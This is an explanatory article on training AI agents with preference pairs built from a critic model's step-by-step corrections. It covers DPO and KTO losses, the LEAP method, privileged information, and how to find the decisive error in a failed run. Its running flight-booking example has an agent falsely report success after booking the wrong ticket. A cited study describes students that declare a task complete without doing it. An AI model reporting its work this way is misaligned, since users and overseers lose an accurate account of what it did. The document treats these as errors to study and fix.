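# Building preference data from a critic model's corrections of agent trajectories

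## Agent trajectories and preference training

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several turns, acting on software such as a web browser or a booking system and reading the result before it acts again. One way to train an agent to make fewer mistakes is to have a second model, the critic, review the record of an attempt and rewrite the steps that went wrong. Each rewrite produces a pair of versions of the same step, with the critic's version supposedly the better one. Enough of these pairs make a dataset for preference training, a family of methods in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The model being trained is called the student, and the critic is often, but not always, a stronger model.

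### The record of an attempt

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the format that much later work on agent training has kept. The model repeatedly writes a piece of reasoning, takes an action, and receives an observation, which is whatever the environment returns, such as a web page, a search result or an error message. The reasoning doesn't change the environment or produce an observation; it only adds to the text on which the next action depends. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, a model using this format outperformed agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 10 points higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both environments appear often in experiments on correcting agents.

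One turn of the agent, its reasoning together with the action that follows, makes up a step. Write $u$ for the user's instruction, $y_t$ for the agent's step number $t$, and $o_t$ for the observation that comes after it. A trajectory of $n$ steps is then

$$\tau = (u, y_1, o_1, y_2, o_2, \dots, o_{n-1}, y_n).$$

The history $h_t = (u, y_1, o_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ is everything the agent can see when it begins step $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the student, treated as a probability distribution over possible next steps given the history, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable weights. If the critic rewrites step $k$, the prefix of that correction is the history $h_k$, and the suffix is the rest of the record after $y_k$, $(o_k, y_{k+1}, \dots, y_n)$. The suffix begins with the observation that the student's original action produced.

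An example makes this concrete. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a certain day, and the run goes like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to see the flights on this route. | Search for flights | 38 flights, refundable and non-refundable mixed |
| 2 | The user wants the cheapest, so I should order them by price. | Sort by price | The same 38 flights, with a non-refundable fare at the top |
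| 3 | The first result is the cheapest. | Book the first result | Confirmation of a non-refundable ticket |
| 4 | The booking went through. | Report success to the user | (the run ends) |

The user now has the wrong ticket and a message saying that all is well. The critic rewrites step 2 as $\tilde{y}_2$, with reasoning that only refundable fares qualify and an action that filters for those fares and then sorts by price. The prefix of $\tilde{y}_2$ consists of the instruction, the search and the list of 38 flights. The suffix contains the unfiltered list sorted by price, the booking, the confirmation and the false report.

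### Learning by imitation

The simplest way to train an agent is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer takes trajectories that went well, usually from a stronger model or a person, and raises the probability that the student gives to each step in them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t).$$

Fine-tuning on expert trajectories is simple but can work well. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, on such trajectories. Its average reward rose from 17.9 to 63.1 out of 100 on WebShop, and from 0 to 60.0 on ALFWorld tasks of types included in its training data.

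But SFT shows the student only what an expert did, with no rejected alternative to teach it what to avoid. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, stress a related weakness, compounding errors. A small mistake takes the student into a situation that the expert data do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. An expert's record of the flight task, for example, would contain a search, a filter, a sort and a booking, but would not show what to do when the cheapest fare on the screen is one that the user cannot accept.

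The SFT loss sums over the agent's steps and skips the observations, because the agent did not write them. In practice, the trajectory is one long string of tokens (words or parts of words), and the trainer multiplies each token's loss by a mask, which is 1 for the agent's tokens and 0 for all others. Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why* that without the mask, the student learns to predict what a tool would return, and may then invent web pages and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool and reading the answer. The student still sees the masked observations. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, keeps them in the context so that later turns can depend on them.

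Masking observations is a newer practice than the trajectory format itself. In their 2022 fine-tuning experiments, Yao and colleagues trained smaller models to reproduce whole trajectories, including the observations. By 2025 masking had become common in reinforcement learning too. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) masked the passages that a search engine returns, and they credit this with steadier training. *ZeroSearch* (2025) tested masking on a three-billion-parameter model and reported an average score of 36.07 over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 34.53 without it. The gap is modest, and two of the seven datasets showed none, so Verma's argument is perhaps a better defence of masking than this result. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) excludes observations from the loss by default but allows an additional loss on them, for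 trainers who want the student to model its environment.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a context and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the flight example the context is the prefix $h_2$, the chosen response is the critic's $\tilde{y}_2$ and the rejected response is the student's own $y_2$. Everything in the prefix, observations and earlier steps alike, serves only as context, so the loss scores the two versions of step 2 and nothing else. (When the two responses are whole trajectories, observations lie inside them and the trainer has to mask them there.)

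To learn from such pairs one needs a rule that connects "better" with numbers. The usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, such as matches between teams. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(h, y)$, and that the probability of the chosen response $y_w$ winning against the rejected response $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

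$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid h) = \frac{e^{r(h, y_w)}}{e^{r(h, y_w)} + e^{r(h, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(h, y_w) - r(h, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, a fact that soon becomes useful.

### The DPO loss

The older recipe for preference training had two stages. Developers first fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs can do the work of both stages. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has a known best solution,

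$$\pi^*(y \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)\, e^{r(h,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before preference training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(h,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h)$. The awkward term is $Z(h)$, since computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains, with the student $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal policy, is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

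$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid h)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid h)}\right]\right),$$

averaged over the dataset. Each log-ratio measures how much likelier or less likely a response has become since preference training began. The difference between the two, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin. The loss falls as the margin grows.

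Suppose that the two versions of step 2 have the following log-probabilities, summed over their tokens, at some point during training:

| | Critic's version (chosen) | Student's version (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Under the reference model | −42 | −30 |
| Under the student now | −38 | −33 |
| Log-ratio | +4 | −3 |

At first the student and the reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were 0, the margin was 0 and the loss was $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Now the log-ratios differ by 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.7, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7) = 0.40$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the margin would be 3.5 and the loss 0.03. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss small after a smaller change, which keeps the student closer to the reference model. Song and colleagues, who used DPO as their second stage of training, set $\beta$ to 0.1 for WebShop and 0.5 for ALFWorld.

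Although the loss has dropped by two fifths, the student is still about 150 times likelier to write the old step than the new one (log-probabilities of −33 and −38). DPO rewards movement relative to the reference model, so a positive margin does not mean that the student will now filter for refundable fares. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −8 would give exactly the same loss, even though the critic's version would be less likely than before, an effect called likelihood displacement.

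The gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. It weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the flight pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.33 now. A pair that the student already separates by a large margin contributes little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate into meaningless text without this weighting.

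$Z(h)$ cancels only when both responses follow the same history. Shi and colleagues point out that this fails over many turns, because each trajectory passes through different states, and they derive a modified loss for that case. The original derivation still holds for two versions of a single step, since they share a prefix, but $r$ then scores that step rather than the outcome of the run.

Sometimes a trainer has no pairs, only a good step with no bad alternative, or a step that a critic has flagged as wrong without writing a replacement. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues in *KTO* (2024), needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each response. It computes the same log-ratio as DPO, but compares it with a reference point $z_0$ instead of with another response. $z_0$ is a running estimate of how far the student has drifted from the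 reference model overall. For a desirable response the loss falls as $\sigma(\beta(\text{log-ratio} - z_0))$ rises, and for an undesirable one as $\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \text{log-ratio}))$ rises, with a separate weight for each class. Raising the probability of every response achieves nothing, because $z_0$ rises too. Splitting $n$ pairs into $2n$ separate examples discards the information about which responses belonged together, but KTO still outperformed DPO in several of the paper's tests. On grade-school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO on the same data. These tests used single responses, not agent runs.

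### What a correction adds to a failed run

None of this requires a critic. Song and colleagues built their pairs from whole runs, with an expert's successful trajectory as the chosen side and the student's failed attempt at the same task as the rejected side. Training on these pairs raised average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of simulated science experiments. But they acknowledge that such a pair treats the agent as having gone wrong from the beginning. In the flight example, training on the whole failed run would lower the probability of both the sensible search in step 1 and the careless sort in step 2.

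This is the credit assignment problem, which *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the difficulty of tracing one reward at the end of a run to the few decisions that determined it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) also warns against suppressing useful actions because they occurred in a failed run. Verma thinks a failed trajectory is usually mostly correct, with one bad step, and cites a loss of about 6.5% in success rate from pairing whole runs. That figure is second-hand and comes from work on a single method, so the loss may differ for other agents.

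Some methods locate the point where a trajectory goes wrong without correcting it. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) restarted a model several times from intermediate points of its solutions and counted how often it reached the right answer. They trained a scoring model on those counts and used it to build further preference pairs from solutions that all reached the right answer. Accuracy on a test of logical reasoning rose from 53.1% with outcome-only pairs to 55.5%. Such scores show where a solution became less promising, but they do not supply a better step. The student has to find that step itself, and it may never try one such as filtering for refundable fares, however many attempts it makes.

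A correction identifies the faulty step and shows what to do instead. *HINT-SD* (2026) has a model read a complete failed run, pick out the steps that mattered to the failure and write a short correction for each. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) go further and have the critic rewrite the step. Given the history and the student's step, it returns new reasoning and a new action, which can then serve as the chosen side of a preference pair, with the student's original as the rejected side. For the failed booking, the pair rejects the sort without penalizing the search in step 1, and its chosen side contains the filter that the student left out.

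## What the critic is asked to supply

A correction is a complete replacement for one step. The critic receives the history $h_k$, the student's step $y_k$ and, in many systems, some further information $s$. It returns

$$\tilde{y}_k \sim C(\cdot \mid h_k, y_k, s),$$

which has the same form as the step it replaces: a piece of reasoning, then an action that the environment could carry out at that point. "Filter for refundable fares, then sort by price" is a correction of step 2 in the flight task only if the booking site has such a filter. "Be more careful about fare conditions" is not a correction, however sound the advice, because the agent cannot execute it.

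Critics often produce more than a corrected action. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a label that marks the step as right or wrong, a written critique that explains the error, and a corrected action. Only the corrected action can be used directly as the chosen side of a preference pair.

### Scores, rankings and critiques

Scoring a step or ranking several candidate steps does not add any step that the student has not already written.

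A critique can contain an idea that the agent lacks, but the agent must turn it into an action. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called Critique-Guided Improvement. At each turn, the agent proposes five candidate actions. A critic comments on how much each one contributes, whether it is possible and whether it is efficient, then grades it from "Very Poor" to "Excellent" and suggests a revision. The agent reads the critiques and writes the action it will take. With Llama-3-8B as the agent, the average score over three environments was 12.65 without help, 23.64 with a model that only scored the candidates, and 61.44 with a critic trained for this task.

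The agent has to be able to use the advice, though. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same agent on expert runs, it scored 51.66 alone and 62.21 with the critic. The second score was hardly better than the untuned agent's with the same critic. On WebShop, critiques from GPT-4o lowered the tuned agent's score from 76.12 to 55.65. To fix this, they added training examples in which the agent answers a critique with a good action. Without those examples, the average score after one round of training was 50.37 instead of 68.50.

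A correction leaves the student nothing to interpret. It is harder for the critic to produce, because the critic has to find an action that works rather than only notice that something is wrong.

### Demonstrations

An expert demonstration starts from the beginning of the task, so each step depends on the expert's own earlier steps. A demonstration of the flight task therefore doesn't show what to do on the screen the student faces at step 3. A critic can correct that step directly by pointing out that the student hasn't checked whether the first fare is refundable and should apply the filter before booking anything.

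The gap can matter a great deal. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on runs from Gemma 4 31B, which outperformed all three. Their success rates on WebShop fell from 24–43% to 15–19%. The agents kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns, as if they had learned to explore like the expert but not when to stop. The same method improved all three models on τ²-bench, a test of simulated airline and retail customer service, so demonstrations aren't always a poor source.

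### Pairs that need no critic

Preference pairs can come from demonstrations as well. Song and colleagues pair whole runs, while Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, pair single steps taken from an expert's record. The differences from a correction pair lie in who wrote each side and whose history forms the context:

| Kind of pair | Context | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The student's own prefix | The critic's rewrite of the step | The student's step |
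| Song and colleagues | The instruction alone | A successful run, usually the expert's | A failed run, usually the student's |
| Chen and Yuille | The expert's prefix | The expert's step | A mistake that the student samples there |

The method of Song and colleagues relies on a fixed set of expert runs, and repeating it soon stops helping. On WebShop and the simulated science experiments, performance began to decline after the third round. On ALFWorld, the agent was already worse after the second round than with SFT alone. They also tried judging single steps. They replayed an expert's run up to some point, let the student write the next step, and judged that step by the final reward. With the settings that had worked for whole runs, the average reward on WebShop fell to 8.3. Gentler settings brought it to 62.8, still slightly below its level before preference training. They suspect that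 the final reward doesn't measure a single action accurately, and suggest having GPT-4 find the bad action instead, which is close to what a critic does.

Chen and Yuille avoid the problem by treating the expert's step as correct. At each point in an expert's trajectory, the student model proposes four candidate steps without executing them. The trainer discards any that are equivalent to the expert's step and uses the most likely of the rest as the rejected step in a preference pair. On τ-bench retail, an earlier customer-service benchmark, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% with SFT and 41.4% with this method. The method also rewrites the training data in several formats, but SFT on the rewritten data reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain probably came from the preference pairs. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while reinforcement learning with fresh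 runs took 13.6 times as long.

For step 2 of the flight task, this method could well produce the same pair as a critic, because the student and the expert would both have begun with the same search. It could not produce a pair for step 3. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their pairs exist only at states in the expert data, not at new states reached through the student's own mistakes.

### From revised answers to revised steps

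Researchers trained models on rewritten versions of their own output before applying the idea to agents. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a well-known early example from the AI company Anthropic, gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer under one of 16 written principles and then rewrote it, repeating the cycle to produce four revisions per prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions.

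They collected their preference data in a separate stage, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to a prompt and another model picked the less harmful one. This is a ranking, in the terms used above. They did not pair the revisions with the original answers. A correction pair combines the two stages by using the rewrite, which they used as a target for imitation, as the chosen side of a comparison.

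Bai and colleagues also noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. A revision can therefore be better than the critique that led to it. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made little difference. The principles targeted harmlessness, and harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision while helpfulness scores fell.

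Unlike an answer to a harmful prompt, an agent's step depends on earlier steps and affects later ones, and a mistake may show only several steps later. Work on agents therefore also drew on imitation learning, particularly DAgger, a 2011 method in which the learner acts and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. Choudhury and Sodhi's LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege) applies this to language models.

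### How LEAP works

Training begins with SFT on demonstrations, which gives a first student, $\pi_0$. Each round then has four stages:

1. The current student attempts the training tasks, and the trainer records its reasoning, actions and observations.
2. For each failed run, the trainer gathers facts that would help to solve the task but that the student never saw.
3. The critic, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the whole run together with those facts and returns its corrections.
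4. The trainer adds the corrections to the data and trains the next student.

After the last round, the trainer keeps whichever student did best on validation tasks.

The critic returns a structured record that starts with a summary of the student's mistakes, followed by an entry for every step. In ALFWorld, each entry contains the original observation, reason and action, copied from the run, then a corrected reason and a corrected action. The prompts for WebShop and for InterCode, a benchmark of command-line tasks, add an "is_corrected" field and instruct the critic to use corrections sparingly. If that field is false, the step has no corrected version and so can't form a preference pair.

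The prompts require the critic to assume that the student followed its original path up to the step $t$ being rewritten. Each corrected step therefore replaces a single step, given the original steps before it, and the corrected steps together don't form a new run. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the prompts also require the corrected action to be one that the environment offers at that step.

The results of successive rounds are below. They are percentage success rates for InterCode and for unfamiliar games in ALFWorld, and scores out of 100 for WebShop.

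| Task and student | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GPT-4o acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 8B | 65.7 | 91.0 | 83.6 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop, 8B | 29.4 | 51.8 | 61.8 | lower, but above GPT-4o | 58.4 |
| InterCode, 8B | 41.4 | 49.9 | – | – | 71.3 |
| InterCode, 70B | 60.3 | 71.8 | – | – | 71.3 |

Most of the improvement came early, and more rounds did not always help. In the second ALFWorld round, the student failed ten more of the 134 games than in the first. Choudhury and Sodhi trace the drop mainly to two types of task: heating an object, where success fell from 91.3% to 73.9%, and examining one under a lamp, where it fell from 94.4% to 66.7%. Both recovered in the next round. Some of the drop may be chance, since there are so few games of each type, but it is a good reason to keep every round's student and choose among them afterwards.

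The small student's better performance than GPT-4o on ALFWorld is less surprising given that GPT-4o attempted the tasks without the hidden facts it had as a critic. On InterCode, where GPT-4o was already strong without those facts, the 70B student only matched it and the 8B student remained far behind.

These figures show the value of the corrections rather than of preference pairs, since the students learned by SFT on the corrected steps. DPO on the same corrections produced much smaller gains in a trial. Such corrections also help newer models. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four models from 2025 and 2026 on corrected actions alone, and all four improved on both WebShop and τ²-bench, by 1.6 to 17.1 points.

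### What the critic knows and the student does not

The facts gathered in stage 2 are privileged information that the critic sees during training and the student never sees. In ALFWorld, they include the locations of the necessary objects and an ideal sequence of actions. In WebShop, they are the attributes, option and price that the purchase must match, with an example of a suitable product. In InterCode, they are the correct command.

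Such help matters because repairing someone else's attempt can be harder than doing the task. If the student was supposed to heat a mug and has put the wrong object in the microwave, the critic must first work out how to undo that. The help gives the largest advantage where the student has gone wrong. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) restarted a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the middle of failed solutions. The model reached the right answer in 37% of cases alone and in 77% when given a reference solution, while an unrelated reference gave no benefit. For agents, Zeng and colleagues found that taking privileged information away from the critic lowered the trained student's score by 7.5 points on average.

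But a critic with privileged information can write steps that no student could have arrived at. A correction is realisable if the student could have produced it from what it knew at that step. Suppose that the critic in the flight task knows the right answer, flight 17, and that the site shows which fares are refundable only after the agent applies a filter. Here are two corrections of step 2:

| | Reasoning | Action |
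|---|---|---|
| Realisable | The user needs a refundable ticket and this list mixes both kinds of fare. I should narrow it down before comparing prices. | Filter for refundable fares, then sort by price |
| Unrealisable | Flight 17 is the cheapest refundable fare, so I can book it now. | Book flight 17 |

Nothing in the prefix singles out flight 17, and in the next task the answer may be flight 5. Anyone judging by the outcome of this run would still prefer the unrealisable version, because it finishes the task sooner. The realisable version depends only on the instruction and the list. Knowing the answer may have helped the critic notice the missing filter, but the student could have noticed it without the answer.

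What does a student learn from corrections that depend on hidden facts? *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that, under a common training loss, the best it can do is to match the critic's average over everything that the hidden facts might have been:

$$\pi^*(y \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, C(y \mid h, s).$$

(The student's original step is omitted for brevity.) SFT on the critic's outputs has the same optimum. For the flight task, the average is a spread of guesses over flight numbers, each written in the confident tone of a critic that had the answer.

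The average can also be useful. An ALFWorld critic that knows where the phone is will tend to send the student there. Over thousands of games, the average of these corrections reflects where phones usually are, which gives the student a sensible order to search in. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute most of their student's lead over GPT-4o to this kind of search. GPT-4o also looked in likely places, but its estimates of where objects would be came from the internet rather than the game.

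Realisability is thus a matter of degree. A correction that points the student towards desks can carry some hidden information and still teach a good habit. LEAP aims for such corrections by prompting the critic to use the privileged facts without revealing them and to justify each action by a general principle. This raises separate questions, because the critic's reasons are then written to hide their source.

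### LEAP's performance bound

Choudhury and Sodhi express the trade-off as a theorem. After any number of rounds, at least one of the students trained so far satisfies

$$J_{\text{student}} \ge J_{\text{critic}} - T H (\epsilon + \gamma).$$

$T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $J_{\text{student}}$ is the student's expected total reward. $J_{\text{critic}}$ is the expected total reward that the critic would get if it did the task itself with access to the privileged information.

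The recoverability coefficient, $H$, is the largest difference that one action can make to the total reward if the critic takes over immediately afterwards. Sorting a list the wrong way barely changes the total reward, because the critic can still filter the list, but buying a non-refundable ticket may forfeit all of the reward. Because $H$ measures the worst case, the purchase sets its value for the whole task.

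The realisability gap, $\epsilon$, is the average distance between the action choices of the critic, given the hidden facts, and those of the best possible student, given only the history. The average is over the states that a student visits, using the student for which it is largest. The average regret, $\gamma$, measures how much worse the successive students do, because they are still learning, than the best single student in hindsight. It shrinks over the rounds if the student is updated in a suitable way, such as by retraining on all the data so far.

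More privileged information raises $J_{\text{critic}}$ and makes mistakes easier to recover from, but it also widens the realisability gap. The theorem doesn't say where the balance lies, and its guarantee is weak in practice. Take a task of 30 steps with a reward of 1 for success, a critic that always succeeds and $H = 0.5$. The bound is then

$$J_{\text{student}} \ge 1 - 30 \times 0.5 \times (\epsilon + \gamma).$$

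If $\epsilon + \gamma$ is 0.01, the bound guarantees the student a success rate of at least 85%. If it is 0.1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the critic supplies the right action in every state the student reaches, whereas LEAP corrects only failed runs. The bound is best read as showing which quantities trade off against each other.

The same analysis suggests a compromise critic that stays as close as possible to the fully informed one while differing by at most a fixed amount, $\delta$, from the same critic without privileged information. The realisability gap is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ if the student can imitate the uninformed critic, which is hard for a small model. One could build such a critic by sampling several corrections and favouring those to which it would also assign high probability without the privileged information.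 That requires the critic's probabilities, which GPT-4o did not make available, so LEAP relies on the wording of its prompts instead.

### How much the critic should reveal

To test the trade-off, Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the ALFWorld prompt, ranging from no use of the privileged information to unrestricted use. They trained a student for one round with each version, starting each time from the student that succeeded in 65.7% of games. Success rose to 73.1% with no privileged information and to about 91% with the middle version, LEAP's usual prompt. With unrestricted use, success fell to 5.2%, or 7 out of 134 games.

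In the paper's example, the student's task involves finding two kettles. The critic without privileged information suggests cabinets and countertops, which is reasonable but wrong in this game. The middle critic sends the student to stove burner 4 because kettles are often found on burners. The unrestricted critic sends it to the same burner "as it contains the kettle". The last two corrections have the same action, so the privileged information is revealed only in the unrestricted critic's reasoning.

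A change of wording that looked harmless went with a loss of more than 85 points. This was one round in one text game, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is elsewhere, and ALFWorld may be an extreme case because so much of the game is finding things. But the direction of the effect fits later work. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to match, word by word, the predictions of a copy of the same model that was given privileged instructions. In one example, the informed copy fetches a user's music recommendations, counts the artists and submits the most frequent one. The trained student, without the instructions, also works in two steps and ends confidently, but it queries playlists instead of recommendations, announces that the task is complete before computing anything, and submits a variable that it never set. In the worst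 case, students trained this way did worse than the untrained model.

Su and colleagues explain that the student could not learn which data to fetch, because that choice came from the instructions. It learned the decisive manner well because that manner was the same whatever the instructions contained. Something similar probably happened with the kettles. A student trained to state where an object is will keep doing so in games where it lacks that information.

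*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, concludes that the harm from privileged information depends on what the information is, and that the same information can hurt models that reason at length and help ones that only follow instructions. Instead of having the student copy an informed teacher, Su and colleagues put the privileged instructions in the student's own prompt on tasks where it mostly fails, then train on the resulting runs by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the instructions still in the prompt. When tested without the instructions, the student did 7% to 58% better, in relative terms, than one trained by the same reinforcement learning without them. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) keeps a teacher but trains it jointly with the student, as one model that sees the privileged information only in the teacher role.

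Access to hidden facts explains only part of LEAP's success. Choudhury and Sodhi also had a privileged teacher solve the ALFWorld tasks from the beginning, under the same rule against revealing what it knew, and trained a student on those demonstrations. That student succeeded in only 42.5% of games. When it succeeded, it took 8.4 actions on average, compared with 10.1 for the student trained on corrections. But it had never seen a failed search, and when one happened it tended to revisit the same places or invent objects.

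### The student as its own critic

A critic with privileged information may not need to be a stronger model than the student. Choudhury and Sodhi replaced GPT-4o with the student's own model, Llama-3-8B, and gave it the privileged information. On ALFWorld, the student rose from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, matching the best result with GPT-4o as critic. One round with GPT-4o as critic but no privileged information had reached only 73.1%, so on this task the privileged information helped more than a stronger critic did.

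The result was different on WebShop. When the student acted as its own critic, its score rose from 29.4 to 36.8 and then 39.8, far short of the 61.8 it reached with GPT-4o as critic. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that the privileged information there is less informative. The critic gets a list of required attributes, but it needs to be a capable model to work out which link to click next or whether to settle for the product on the screen.

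A model's comments on its own actions can lower its performance when it has no privileged information. Yang and colleagues found that self-critique during the task lowered the average score of the untuned agent from 12.65 to 10.19, and that of the fine-tuned agent from 51.66 to 34.13. Zeng and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the reference actions and grading criteria and had it correct its own runs. After training on those corrected actions alone, it improved from 53.1% to 59.6% on WebShop, but only from 65.1% to 66.7% on τ²-bench.

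## Which step is corrected, and what comes before and after it

Even a well-informed critic's correction is of little use if the corrected step had little to do with the failure. After the critic picks a step, the dataset builder has to choose which history to use as context for the preference pair. The builder also has to decide what to do with the rest of the recorded run, because it followed from the step the critic replaced.

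### First, local and decisive errors

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, most of which don't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026), annotators marked every wrong step in 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks and found 381 local errors, or 7.62 per run. In each run, the benchmarks label one error as the cause of the failure. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 104 lasted until the end of the run. The remaining 22 were left in place but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the count.

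A local error is a step that is wrong whatever its consequences, and the first error is the earliest such step in the run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for calling a step an error. The agent must commit to a decision rather than just read something, the decision must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it must take the task off the paths that lead to a solution. The second condition rules out hindsight, much as realisability does for corrections. For example, an agent that books a fare the site wrongly labelled refundable has not made an error in this sense.

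A decisive error is a step that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned the failed run into a success. To test for one, Qi and colleagues keep every earlier step unchanged and assume every later step goes correctly. They call the earliest decisive error the critical error. It is the natural target for a critic that can make only one edit.

In the flight task, the false report in step 4 is a local error worth correcting, but it is not decisive, because an honest report would still leave the user with the wrong ticket. The run would have succeeded if the agent had filtered the list instead of booking in step 3, or instead of sorting in step 2. Step 2 is the earlier of the two, so it is the critical error. But sorting by price did no harm in itself, because the agent could still have filtered the list before booking. By Rahman and colleagues' conditions, the first error is therefore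 arguably step 3.

The answer depends on who acts after the step in question. Suppose that a perfect agent succeeds whenever success is still possible, and that the student rarely notices a non-refundable fare. The chances of success might then look like this:

| Step taken | If a perfect agent continues | If the student continues |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, original: sort by price | 100% | 10% |
| Step 2, corrected: filter, then sort | 100% | 90% |
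| Step 3, original: book the first result | 0% | 0% |
| Step 3, corrected: filter for refundable fares | 100% | 90% |

With a perfect agent on both sides of the comparison, only step 3 matters. With the student on both sides, step 2 matters nearly as much. Qi and colleagues' test mixes the two columns, because it sets the student's actual failure against a perfect continuation of the corrected step. That makes it easy for an early misstep to count as decisive. For training, the student's column is the more useful one, since the student will have to finish the task itself. (The recoverability coefficient in LEAP's bound is a difference within the other column, with the critic in place of the perfect agent.)

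Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed ones. These failures built up over several weak decisions, and one correction would probably not have prevented them. Errors also cluster. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. A critic that corrects every error in a cluster may be repeatedly correcting the consequences of one mistake.

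### How well models find the step

People mostly agree about where a run went wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other at 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on much longer coding runs. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed at 0.73 on the location of the first error.

Models do much worse. Qi and colleagues gave seven of them complete failed runs and asked for the critical step, counting only exact matches. They also tested their own system, TRAJDEBUG:

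| Source of the runs | Average length in steps | Best of seven models | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 28.7 | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| τ²-bench | 29.3 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| WebShop | 51.8 | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| ALFWorld | 60.0 | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to large codebases) | 119.7 | 17.4% | 24.4% |

Accuracy tends to fall as runs get longer. When Qi and colleagues grouped all the runs by length, the accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on the shortest runs to below 15% on the longest. The evidence that a step is wrong may be in an instruction or observation dozens of steps earlier, and a longer run also contains more local errors to choose among.

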